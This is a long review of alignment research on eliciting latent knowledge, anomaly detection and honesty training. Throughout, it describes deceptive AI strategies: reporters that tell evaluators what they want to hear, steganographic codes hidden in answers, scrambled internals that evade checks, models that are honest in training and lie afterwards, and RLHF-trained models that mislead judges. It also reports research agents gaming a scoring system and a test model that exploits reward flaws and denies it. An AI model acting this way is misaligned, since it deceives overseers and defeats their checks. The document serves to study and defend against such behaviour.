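$$\Omega(R) = T_{\text{predictor}}(\text{activations that } R \text{ reads}) + T_{\text{reporter}}(R)$$

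Without the second term, a reporter could read only the raw inputs and repeat the predictor's work itself.

Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen, takes the diamond and leaves, and the screen later rips. The direct translator can answer "no, the diamond is gone" as soon as the predictor has represented the theft. The human simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip, because that determines what a viewer will believe.

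The order can also be reversed. A very competent thief might first fix the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and then steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Suppose the predictor works through events in order, reaching the tampering at step 100 and the theft at step 500. At step 100, it is unclear whether the diamond will be stolen, but it is already clear that no viewer will think so. A reporter could save time by stopping as soon as it can establish *either* that the diamond is safe *or* that people will believe it is. It would then answer "safe" 400 steps before the direct translator discovered the theft. This rule gives the right answers on training clips that people label correctly, so training can favour it if it ever saves time on those clips.

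### Tying the reporter to one predictor

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. For example, it might determine whether the diamond is in the room by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, a test that would produce gibberish with a different predictor. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. ARC therefore considered penalizing a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with.

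If people already know what the human net is like, a description of how it maps onto the predictor also reveals a lot about the predictor. The direct translator's parameters could then be used both to translate and to help specify the predictor, so describing the two together might take fewer parameters than describing the same predictor with a human simulator.

A bad reporter can defeat the penalty by memorizing the predictor. Before each answer, it checks a random part of the predictor. If the predictor is the one it expects, it answers as the human simulator would, and otherwise it answers nonsense. This reporter works with exactly one predictor and takes hardly any extra time. It needs extra parameters to store a description of the predictor, but that description may be short even when the predictor is enormous, just as a few physical laws can govern a vast number of atoms.

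Christiano and colleagues noticed a gap in their own objection. A good predictor also needs a description of how the world starts out, including everything it knows about human psychology, and that description is not short. They doubted that this would make the penalty work, but considered the question open.

### Looking for inconsistent stories

The human simulator treats each clip separately and gives whatever answer a person would find convincing, so its answers might look odd when compared across many clips. In ARC's example, a thief will take the diamond unless the vault stops them, which it has a 1% chance of doing. The vault also has a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems wrong.

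Some plans share an innocent-looking feature, $X$, such as reading one location in memory over and over, which is in fact the first step towards corrupting the camera. The predictor understands this and puts the chance of tampering at 49% when $X$ is present. A person may notice $X$ but doesn't know what it means, so for that person the chance stays at 1%. The two reporters then give these answers about plans with $X$:

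| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody tampered with the camera | 49% | about 25% |
| The diamond is safe | 1% | about 25% |
| Both | about 0.5% | under 1% |
| Both, if the two were independent | about 0.5% | about 6% |

The human simulator's figures follow from the footage, which shows a diamond about half the time. A person who sees the diamond thinks tampering and a successful defence are equally likely, so the human simulator reports each about 25% of the time. It almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the picture. An evaluator could penalize this strange negative correlation.

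But a bad reporter can learn to look consistent. It could start from the human simulator's answers, search for correlations that would arouse suspicion, and adjust the answers to remove them. The right direction for each adjustment depends on whether people overestimate or underestimate the chance that the diamond will appear safe. Running the full predictor many times to find out might take more computation than translating, but a much smaller model could be enough. If the human net has size $N$ and the predictor's has size $10^{12}N$, an intermediate model of size $2N$ might expose the same human errors with a tiny fraction of the computation.

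This argument relies on a convenient intermediate model, and Christiano and colleagues called it "very far from watertight". They thought it quite possible that some consistency check would make honesty the policy that needs the least computation. Their hope resembles a result in complexity theory that a verifier with little computing power can check far more claims by questioning two provers who cannot communicate than by questioning one, because each has to stick to a shared story without knowing what the other was asked.

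The penalties might also be useful together even if none is reliable alone. If ARC had needed to handle a powerful AI at short notice, it would have trained many reporters with different combinations of penalties and treated a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. A human simulator fails by reporting that nothing is wrong, so even one report of tampering deserves attention. This reasoning would not hold if training rewarded any of the reporters for reporting tampering or for disagreeing with the others.

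### The prize for new proposals

By early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had combined its counterexamples into one hypothetical world in which any new proposal had to work. In that world, the predictor's net is arbitrarily large but takes less description than the human net. Translating even one human concept requires reading a fixed fraction of the predictor's nodes. People cannot think of questions that require the human simulator to do difficult inference, and in some situations the AI can predict what people will believe before it has worked out what is true.

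ARC gave prizes to proposals that it could break only by assuming something further about the world, so winning did not mean solving ELK. Of the 197 proposals, 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 received honourable mentions worth $1,000 each. Nobody won the $50,000 ARC offered for an especially promising new idea.

The largest group of prizewinning proposals tried to make the reporter useful to a second AI. A simpler, related idea was to reward answers that vary with the predictor's state, since the human simulator gives the same answer in every world that produces the same footage. The Alignment Research Center pointed out that a bad reporter could use the predictor's state as a random seed to pick a world that fits the footage, then describe that world, so its answers would vary as much as the reward required without being true.

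A second AI makes this harder because it has to use the answers. In the most common version, it uses them to guess the predictor's activations, and the reporter earns a reward if the guesses are good. True answers should help with this much more than random stories, because true answers contain information about the predictor's state that the human simulator throws away.

The reporter can cheat by hiding a code in its answers, a practice called steganography. It could vary its phrasing without changing the meaning, or give arbitrary answers to questions that people cannot check, using a convention that the second AI learns to decode. *ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts* acknowledges hidden information as the biggest flaw in its proposal for a reporter meant to be useful to the model itself. Several entrants tried to block the simple codes by restricting answers to a few fixed options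 and requiring them to be consistent. To break these versions, ARC had to suppose that a reporter can efficiently encode a message in its choice among complete, consistent stories. The reporter might use details that the footage does not settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Evaluators could leave out irrelevant questions like that one, but they must ask whether somebody tampered with the camera. If the tampering is undetectable, the footage does not settle that question either, so the reporter may use its answer as part of the code.

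Sam Marks, another entrant, proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous. Imagine a series of thefts in which a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera, taking one second the first time, half a second the second time, and half as long again on each later attempt. On the tenth attempt, the whole movement falls between two frames, so a viewer sees nothing. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost identical, and the direct translator gives almost identical answers about them. The human simulator reports a theft nine times and then abruptly says that the diamond is safe. A penalty could compare pairs of nearby predictor states, $z$ and $z'$:

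$$\Omega(R) = \text{average of } \frac{|R(z) - R(z')|}{\lVert z - z' \rVert}$$

This works if similar activations represent similar worlds, but they may not. A predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely changes the activations but reverses the meaning. The direct translator's answers would then have to change abruptly, and the human simulator could easily be the smoother of the two. Training the predictor to use a smoother representation doesn't obviously help, because the world itself can change abruptly. For example, a slight change in a ball's momentum can lead to an abrupt change in its position a few seconds later.

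Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer were among the entrants who proposed compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. One network would reduce the state to a short summary, $Z$, that the reporter could use to answer many questions. Another network would try to reconstruct the footage from $Z$, and training would penalize the summary if the reconstruction succeeded. The human simulator needs the footage, so removing it should leave only direct translation.

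But the compressor can run the human simulator before the footage disappears to work out what a person would believe, then store those beliefs in the shortest possible code. This summary is shorter than anything a direct translator could use, because it discards every fact that means nothing to people. ARC was not sure this was computationally feasible, since the most obvious version requires listing every possible world. ARC expected the best practical compressor to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others. That would be a partial success, but nobody could say in advance which answers to trust.

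Another approach was to train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, penalizing only the change from each reporter to the next. This was close to a view that ARC considered common among machine-learning researchers, that if a model is honest early in training, small updates will keep it honest. The approach runs into difficulty when a predictor acquires a second, quite different way of making predictions. For example, a predictor that tracked the Game of Life by its moving shapes might begin to track individual cells too. Even if the new method starts with little influence, the direct translator has to learn an entirely new translation for it. Adding a human simulator for that part alone may require a smaller change, and the reporter would then answer honestly or dishonestly depending on how the predictor happened to store a fact.

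Some entrants wanted to recognize the human simulator by its contents. Because it includes a model of people, a second network that reads the reporter's activations should be able to predict human behaviour easily, and training could penalize any reporter for which this succeeds. But a program can be scrambled so that it does the same job while its useful parts are hard to extract. If the human simulator needs much less computation than the direct translator, a scrambled human simulator may also need less, and the penalty would then favour a reporter whose model of people is hidden. Adding a check on internals to the training loss can therefore produce reporters that pass the check without being honest.

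### From penalties to interpretability

Researchers could try to read information directly from a model's activations instead of training the model to report it. This is one aim of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. In the easiest case, one neuron is active exactly when the predictor represents a diamond in the room. Researchers could find that neuron by hand or train a reporter with a penalty for reading more than a few neurons, and either method should work. They would still have to check that the neuron doesn't represent "a person would think there is a diamond" instead, which they might be able to tell from its connections to other neurons.

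Christiano and colleagues worried more about cases in which a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the model's internals. In the worst cases, describing where the predictor represents "diamond" takes more information than describing the predictor itself. A sufficiently flexible interpretation method can then construct the pattern researchers hoped to find, much as a flexible reporter can construct an answer that satisfies its evaluators. Someone still has to decide which of several interpretations is correct.

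Researchers might check whether interpretations of different parts of the model are consistent, or ask which interpretation adds the least structure of its own, which amounts to a regularizer. If they could define both tests completely, they could use them to train a reporter or to automate interpretability, and would have a plausible solution to ELK. ARC therefore saw training a reporter and interpretability as very closely related. The main difference it saw was in method. Interpretability researchers usually start with how existing networks store knowledge and try to keep up as the networks improve, while ARC wanted an approach that would work for any predictor.

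This is a good reason not to treat access to activations as a solution in itself, but a weaker one for pessimism about existing models. In ARC's hard cases, human concepts have no simple counterpart inside the network, and researchers can investigate whether that is true of a given model.

### No solution and no proof of impossibility

Let $T$ be the set of training strategies that ARC had examined. Its result and the result it would have needed to prove that ELK has no worst-case solution differ only in their range:

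$$\text{Argued: for every strategy } S \text{ in } T \text{, there is a possible world in which } S \text{ fails.}$$
$$\text{Needed: for every strategy } S \text{, there is a possible world in which } S \text{ fails.}$$

Even the first statement rests on informal arguments. ARC itself pointed out gaps in the counterexamples to the time penalty and to consistency checks, and most of the other counterexamples depend on a predictor so large that translation takes more computation than simulating a person.

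*Implications of automated ontology identification*, a response to ARC's report, looked for a proof of impossibility. It supposes there is a method that, given correct labels for a set of easy cases, is guaranteed to find a reporter that never says "yes" wrongly and says "yes" to at least one case outside the set. Researchers could add the newly answered cases to the training set and run the method again, collecting a new reporter each time. Since no reporter ever says "yes" wrongly, the collection doesn't either. If they can always find another predictor that computes something useful, the process stops only when the collection answers every case correctly.

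That conclusion seems too good to be true, because it would mean that a limited set of easy labels already settled every hard case, including cases that depend on what people value. Suppose a surgical robot turns a pet dog into its mirror image, molecules included. The dog seems healthy, but it will starve because its body cannot use any food on Earth. A method that learned "healthy" from ordinary dogs would have to classify the mirrored dog as unhealthy, but not a dog that had only been turned around. The write-up describes this as implausible but reports no formal contradiction.

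Readers replied that a reporter could answer "ambiguous" in such cases, and that a realistic method would become less confident further from its training data. Both replies seem right. The paradox assumes a guarantee of never being wrong, which almost no learning method offers, and ARC was asking only about clear cases, such as whether the diamond is in the room. An argument against extending every human concept to every conceivable case does not rule out that narrower goal. The theorem Friedl and colleagues proved in 2026 does not rule it out either, because it covers only strategies that judge behaviour.

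ARC's researchers became more hopeful while working on the penalties. They had first thought that the core of the problem was finding any loss function that prefers the direct translator. By the time they published, several of their techniques seemed to handle the simplest version of that problem, and they were no longer sure that there was a fundamental difficulty rather than a collection of technical ones. Christiano put the chance of a worst-case solution at perhaps 50% and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. ARC was most excited about its vaguest approach, which was to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent.

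## Theory after 2021: explaining normal behaviour and flagging exceptions

People expect a dropped object to fall, so a reporter whose answers often broke this rule would quickly look wrong. Both of ARC's reporters follow the rule, but for different reasons. The direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor already represents a world in which things fall, whereas the human simulator searches for a story that makes sense of the footage. Christiano and colleagues hoped to tell the two apart by tracing why their answers are consistent.

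Researchers thought of a reason as a way to verify that a model is probably consistent. The crudest way is to run the whole model on many inputs and check whether the expected pattern holds. Using the model's structure takes less computation. For example, people expect a diamond that is in a room after 10 minutes to be there after 11. If a strong connection links a neuron representing the diamond's presence at minute 10 to one representing its presence at minute 11, that connection explains most of the pattern.

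Training could then favour reporters whose consistency has a simple reason, or a reason that lies in the predictor and not in the reporter. ARC also considered treating the reason as evidence. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the reporter correctly matches the parts of the predictor's model and the human's model that describe the same things. Finding a reason $r$ makes $H$ likely if

$$\frac{P(r \mid H)}{P(r \mid \text{random reporter})} > \frac{1}{P(H)}$$

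If $H$ starts with a probability of one in a million, $r$ has to be more than a million times as likely under $H$ as it is for a random reporter. The human simulator's consistency should be only weak evidence here, because the simulator would have kept adjusting its story until the story was consistent. But nobody had a definition of "reason" precise enough to calculate either probability.

### Checking the cause instead of asking

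By late 2022, ARC was working almost entirely on a version of this approach that no longer needed a reporter. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts with a set of cases in which the predictor expects the diamond to appear safe and the diamond really is safe. In these predictions, millions of pixels make up a diamond, several cameras show it consistently, and it looks the same from one frame to the next. Something about the model's weights and inputs must explain this very specific pattern. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation may be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.

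When the model predicts a diamond on camera for a new plan, the method checks whether the same explanation still applies. Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture stays the same only because the thief chose a fake that reflects light the same way. The atoms have changed, so the usual explanation fails and the method flags the plan. ARC argued that it may be impossible to steal the diamond while keeping it on camera "for the normal reason".

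Nobody asks the model anything. There is no reporter to train, so training cannot reward a human simulator, and nobody has to translate the model's concept of a diamond into human terms. People only have to supply cases in which they are confident that the diamond stayed where it was. But the method does less than ELK aimed to do, because it can only report whether a prediction has its usual cause.

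Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, while ARC's version looks for unusual processing by the model. It could therefore flag an ordinary-looking clip if the model processes it in an unusual way, and pass a strange-looking clip if the model processes it as usual.

ARC hoped the method would also catch a model that answers truthfully during training in order to survive it, then starts lying afterwards. The truthful answers depend on the model's beliefs and the lies on what it is trying to make people think, so the two should have different explanations even if they use the same parts of the network. This case is less clear-cut than the stolen diamond, because if the model has been seeking power all along, its honesty and its lies have the same ultimate reason. A detector that explained both simply as power-seeking would miss the change.

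### Heuristic arguments

All of this depends on what counts as an explanation. ARC wanted what it calls a heuristic argument, a chain of reasoning that gives a best estimate and that later arguments can overturn. This is weaker than a proof. ARC did not expect anyone to prove, from the weights of a complex predictor, that a diamond in the room now will probably be there in a minute. Mark Xu, who co-wrote ARC's 2022 paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, discussed with Filan (2023) the hope that formalizing such reasoning would lead to a mathematical definition of an anomaly.

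The standard starting point is to presume that two quantities are unrelated until somebody finds a connection. As an invented example, suppose that the camera shows a diamond on 90% of inputs and that a pressure plate under the diamond registers the right weight on 90%. Presuming independence, both happen on $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of inputs. Then somebody notices that each sensor gives its normal reading exactly when the diamond is there. The estimate now needs a correction, the covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together:

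$$P(\text{both}) = P(\text{camera})\,P(\text{plate}) + \text{Cov}(\text{camera}, \text{plate}) = 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90$$

The covariance is 0.09 because both readings match the diamond's presence, which has a variance of $0.9 \times 0.1$. Running the model on many inputs would also have given about 90%, but would not have shown that the extra 9 points come from the diamond.

### Telling a clever defence from a theft

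A real model will have many reasons for predicting a safe-looking diamond, and a few may be bad ones. Suppose that reason $k$ accounts for a share $p_k$ of the cases in the training set. ARC proposed choosing a small number $\varepsilon$ that is larger than the total share of all the bad reasons. Any set of reasons $S$ that leaves out no more than that could then be the complete set of good ones:

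$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

The method flags a new case if even one such set fails to explain it. The table shows how this works for two invented training sets with $\varepsilon = 1\%$.

| Why the diamond appears safe | Thefts fairly common in training | Thefts rare in training |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% | 99.6% |
| The vault stops a thief | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| Somebody tampers with the sensors | 0.5% | 0.1% |
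| **New cases that the method flags** | Tampering | Tampering and successful defences |

In the first training set, an explanation that leaves out tampering still covers 99.5% of cases, but one that leaves out successful defences covers too few. In the second, an explanation that leaves out both still covers 99.6%, so the method treats a clever new defence and a theft as equally suspicious, even though defending the diamond is the AI's whole job.

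ARC considered this a severe problem and offered several replies. An AI allowed to protect the diamond only in familiar ways could still be very capable. For a model that might turn on its developers, flagging every unusual case for people to review may be enough. ARC relied most on a third reply, which uses the relationship between two sensors.

Whether nobody tries to steal the diamond or the vault stops a thief, the diamond is there and both the camera and the plate respond to it. A thief who takes it has to fake each reading. The revised method therefore looks for a partial explanation that covers the sensors' agreement in training and each reading in the new case, but as little as possible of their agreement in the new case. If somebody has tampered with the sensors, the explanation can include that tampering fools the camera and that it fools the plate, but leave out that it makes them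 agree. After a successful defence, the explanation has to include the diamond's presence, because that explains the agreement in training, and so it also covers the agreement in the new case.

This seems like the right kind of answer, but it is only a sketch. ARC mostly set it aside until it knew more about what its explanations would look like, and the risk of constant false alarms remains one of the main objections to the approach.

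### Tests on existing models

ARC thought that existing models posed hard anomaly detection problems but no hard cases of ELK, so experiments on anomaly detection could start immediately. The cleanest test it suggested uses a backdoor, a hidden behaviour trained into a model and triggered only by special inputs. Given a set of clean inputs, the detector must recognize an input that triggers the backdoor. Another suggested test uses the Game of Life. In training, a single moving pattern called a glider always passes one sensor and reaches a second exactly 200 steps later. The detector must notice when two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same timing.

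*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, introduced tests closer to the original problem. It has four text datasets, one of them a simplified version of the diamond vault. In each, a language model learns to predict several measurements of some outcome. When every measurement looks good, a detector has to decide whether the outcome really occurred or something tampered with the measurements. The paper's best techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but were well short of perfect.

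EleutherAI, a research group that works with open language models, tried to detect untruthful behaviour without labelled examples of it. Its *MAD research update* describes tests on models that Mallen and Belrose (2023) had trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. One detector flagged the untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.94. A 2025 follow-up, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many combinations of internal features and scoring rules. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked well on all of them.

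These detectors measure how far a model's internal features are from what is normal in training. They don't explain why the model gave its answer, so they provide evidence that a change of mechanism can often be detected, but little evidence about whether ARC's more ambitious plan can work.

### Whether anyone can find the explanations

A large network might have good explanations that nobody can find. In 2022, ARC granted that there was "a good chance" of this. But it added that in the worst examples it knew of, gradient descent also seemed unable to learn the direct translator, even with correct labels, so any other approach to ELK would probably fail there too.

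David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plans, raised a different problem in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). A language model has learned that "Obama" often follows "Barack", and analysing the model further won't show why this is true. An explanation has to assume some facts like this. But if it can also assume that the model behaves well when asked to, it explains nothing, and a deceptive model would pass the check.

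In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, ARC separated facts about the data from facts about computation. An explanation may assume facts about the data, preferably the simplest ones available, but it must explain everything the model computes. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact, while "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC was once willing to assume the value of a queen in chess without explaining it, for example, but now expects to derive how much losing one lowers a chess program's chance of winning. This position is much clearer than the one Matolcsi criticized, and much more demanding, because ARC now has to account for all of a network's learned structure.

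### Outperforming sampling

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reorganized its research around a goal that is easier to check. *Competing with sampling* (2025) introduced the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that whatever people can estimate by running a model on random inputs, they can estimate at least as well by analysing how the model works. ARC calls the second kind of estimate mechanistic. The main rule for mechanistic estimates is never to assume that a model's unexamined behaviour resembles its examined behaviour. Sampling relies on that assumption, which would be false for a model that behaves well only when tested.

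An example from number theory shows the difference. Each whole number up to $2^{30}$ (about a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 520 of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers score +1 and 480 score −1, sampling gives an estimate of $40/1{,}000 = 0.04$. A mechanistic estimate starts from the presumption that the two scores are equally common and that knowing one number's score doesn't help predict another's. The 1,000 known scores then change only their own part of the total, so the estimate is $40/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004.

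In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported a method that beat sampling at estimating the average output of simple neural networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes how the method does this without running the network. It approximates how the activations at one layer are distributed, including how they vary together, and uses this to approximate the distribution at the next layer. For a network with $n$ neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach an error of about $\varepsilon$, while ARC's method takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, ARC's method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare events. Sampling $N$ inputs gives almost no information about an event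 much rarer than one in $N$, but with similar computation ARC's method sometimes estimated the probability of events 100 times rarer than that to within 30%.

These networks were untrained, with random weights. Training creates more complicated relationships among activations, which the method doesn't track. ARC hopes to record these relationships as they form during training, partly because a trained network could in principle be so scrambled that no practical analysis of its weights would reveal how it works.

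Work on anomaly detection itself has stalled. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), lists it as an optional part of ARC's plan and describes it as "mostly on the back burner". Winer wrote that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it", though many of his colleagues remained optimistic.

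Christiano came back to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he describes two bets. The first is that everything a computer does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, which he puts at less than 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and thinks that if the plan fails, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, he said that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks.

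Christiano also told them that a successful explanation would let people estimate the chance that an incident would look terrible if they investigated it, though it would never show that a model is "trying" to do something. The estimate should jump when the model begins to act against them, unless it acts so subtly that an investigation would find nothing. To cover that case, researchers would have to refer to the causes of their observations as well as the observations themselves, which is the problem that the diamond and the camera posed in 2021. Christiano still expects explanations to help with this problem, but ARC has spent little time on it recently because it first has to find explanations.

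## Experiments that train models to answer honestly

ARC's arguments show that training can reward an answer for looking right, but not how often real models learn to exploit this. To find out, researchers can use questions whose correct answers they know but withhold from the evaluator that supplies the reward. They can then check whether training makes the model's answers more accurate or just more convincing to the evaluator. This works only for questions whose answers somebody can check.

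### Approval training and misleading answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), using two models with about 7 billion weights each. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve set problems. Nothing in the training data or instructions encouraged either model to deceive.

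For the reading questions, the reward came from a system that imitated human judgments. One version imitated people who had judged answers to such questions without a time limit, and another imitated users of a website where people compare chatbots. People in a pilot study usually checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest of the available tests, which numbered 34 on average.

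People then judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question, and ten student programmers had ten minutes for each program. All earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in human approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
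|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the wrong answers had become more convincing.

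Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more plausible. It also stopped writing arguments that began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model's incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators thought of. In one example, its program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's passed 58%, but only the trained model's program fooled the evaluator. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain their mistakes.

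When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

The result is close to what ARC feared, but it doesn't show that the models knew the right answers. A small model that cannot solve a programming problem has no solution to conceal, and training may only have made its mistakes more persuasive. Wen and colleagues also tried a kind of probe that had almost perfectly detected bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but on their own models it did little better than chance. The models may not have represented their answers as wrong, or the probe may have failed to detect that they did.

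The evaluators were also in a hurry, and the experiment did not test whether more time or expertise would have protected them. Later projects have tried to depend less on human approval, either by rewarding honesty separately or by scoring models on benchmarks with known answers.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use a weaker AI as the fallible evaluator. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this setup in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). A small model, the weak teacher, labels a set of questions and makes many mistakes. A larger model, the strong student, then trains on those labels. The student might learn to copy the teacher's mistakes, much as the human simulator copies a person's, or it might use its better understanding of the task to answer correctly where the teacher was wrong.

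The usual measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student trained on weak labels} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

Suppose, for example, that the teacher is right 60% of the time and that the student would be right 90% of the time if it trained on correct labels. If the student is right 75% of the time after training on the teacher's labels, the PGR is $(75 - 60)/(90 - 60) = 0.5$. A student that copies its teacher exactly has a PGR of 0, and a PGR of 1 means that the teacher's labels worked as well as correct ones.

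Burns and colleagues found that students generally outperformed their teachers, though simple training on the weak labels left much of the gap open. This is encouraging because a model does not automatically learn its evaluator's mistakes from the labels. But a small model's mistakes may be harder to predict than a person's, especially for a student trained on an enormous amount of human writing. If so, a student would be more likely to copy a human evaluator.

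*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and traces the main limitations to the teacher's quality and the training objective. Under certain assumptions, it proves that for one class of problems the student outperforms the teacher by at least the amount they disagree. It also warns that too much training makes the student overfit the weak labels. Once the student has learned everything the labels get right, it can reduce its loss further only by learning their errors. This is how ARC expected wrong labels to favour the human simulator, and it means developers may have to stop training while the loss is still falling.

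Jiaxin Wen, who had led the study of misleading answers, later worked on having AI agents tackle the problem. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a teacher with half a billion weights and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. With the accuracies in the example above, the student would be right 67% of the time at a PGR of 0.23 and 89% of the time at 0.97.

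Several of the agents' methods used the student's own representation of the data to decide which labels to trust. This is close to Christiano's early hope that a model could help clean its own training data. One method, which reached 0.75, kept only the half of the examples that scored best on measures such as how well the label fitted the student's activations. Another, which reached 0.93, compared the teacher's labels with a truth direction that the agents had found without labels.

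The 0.97 is weaker evidence than it looks about questions nobody can check, because although the teacher did not have the correct answers, the scoring system used them, and the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked. Some used the score to work out the correct labels for individual test questions, or tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. On a set of mathematics problems, they found that the most common answer was often correct, which let them do well without learning anything from the teacher or the student.

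Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on new kinds of data. Both worked on mathematics, but only one worked on code. When they adapted a method for Anthropic's production training and a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, the result improved by half a point, which could have been noise. They suspected that they had not found a good way to draw out the larger model's own preferences. A method that closes nearly the whole gap on one dataset may do almost nothing on another.

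### Rewarding confessions separately

Training usually discourages a model from admitting that it cheated on a task. For example, a model might earn 10 points for a program that passes its tests, but only because it tampered with the tests. If the evaluator takes the points away when the model admits this, the model gets a higher reward for not admitting it.

In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI published a way to remove this incentive. After its main answer, the model writes a separate "confession" about whether it did anything wrong. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reward for an honest confession does not depend on how well the model did the task. In the example, the model would keep its 10 points and could earn more by admitting to tampering with the tests. Dietz and colleagues report that confessions missed little of the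 misbehaviour in OpenAI's tests.

An evaluator still has to decide whether a confession is honest. This is possible if the cheating leaves a trace, such as an altered test file. If it leaves none, a false but believable confession earns the same reward as a true one, as in ARC's thought experiment. Separating the rewards gives the model less reason to lie but does not help the evaluator see what happened.

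The method could still work on such cases if models that learn to confess when somebody can check also confess when nobody can. A related technique provides some evidence of this. Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and Dietz and colleagues note that these models also became more likely to admit hidden objectives. The researchers knew what the objectives were, but the models had not been trained on questions about them.

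### Split Personality Training

Confession training changes the same weights that the model uses for everything else, so it could in principle make the model worse at its main job. Split Personality Training puts the honest behaviour in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that researchers can switch on and off. The model first answers a user with the adapter off. The researchers then switch the adapter on and add a short prompt, which might say that the model is now free of its earlier constraints and should review its answer honestly. The model, now acting as an "honest persona", writes a review that ends with a verdict of pass or fail. Users never see the review, and the researchers remove it before the conversation continues, so it cannot influence the model's later answers.

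The training data had to contain something that an outside reader would not know. Dietz and colleagues recognised that if a reader could write the reviews from the answers alone, the persona's easiest strategy would be to imitate that reader, as a human simulator does. To avoid this, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write each task with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one designed to cause a particular fault. For example, the second set might tell the model not to upset a user who wants feedback on an essay. Claude then wrote a review after seeing both answers and knowing which instructions had produced each. After filtering, this gave 28,321 examples on 11 topics.

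Like ARC's operator, who labelled her own tricks, Claude can only write examples of faults that it knows how to cause.

The main test used a copy of a model that Anthropic had built for practising audits. Its makers had taught Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, about invented flaws in a reward system, such as favouring answers that mention a country's population in brackets. The model learned to exploit these flaws and to deny doing so.

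| Reviewer | Exploiting answers flagged | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test model, without the adapter | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3, reading the text | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Honest persona, adapter on while rereading the answer | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Honest persona, adapter on only for the review | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

These results are for the best of several prompts, and the researchers trained each version only once. But the differences are large, and a second persona trained without examples of reward exploitation also averaged 96.0%.

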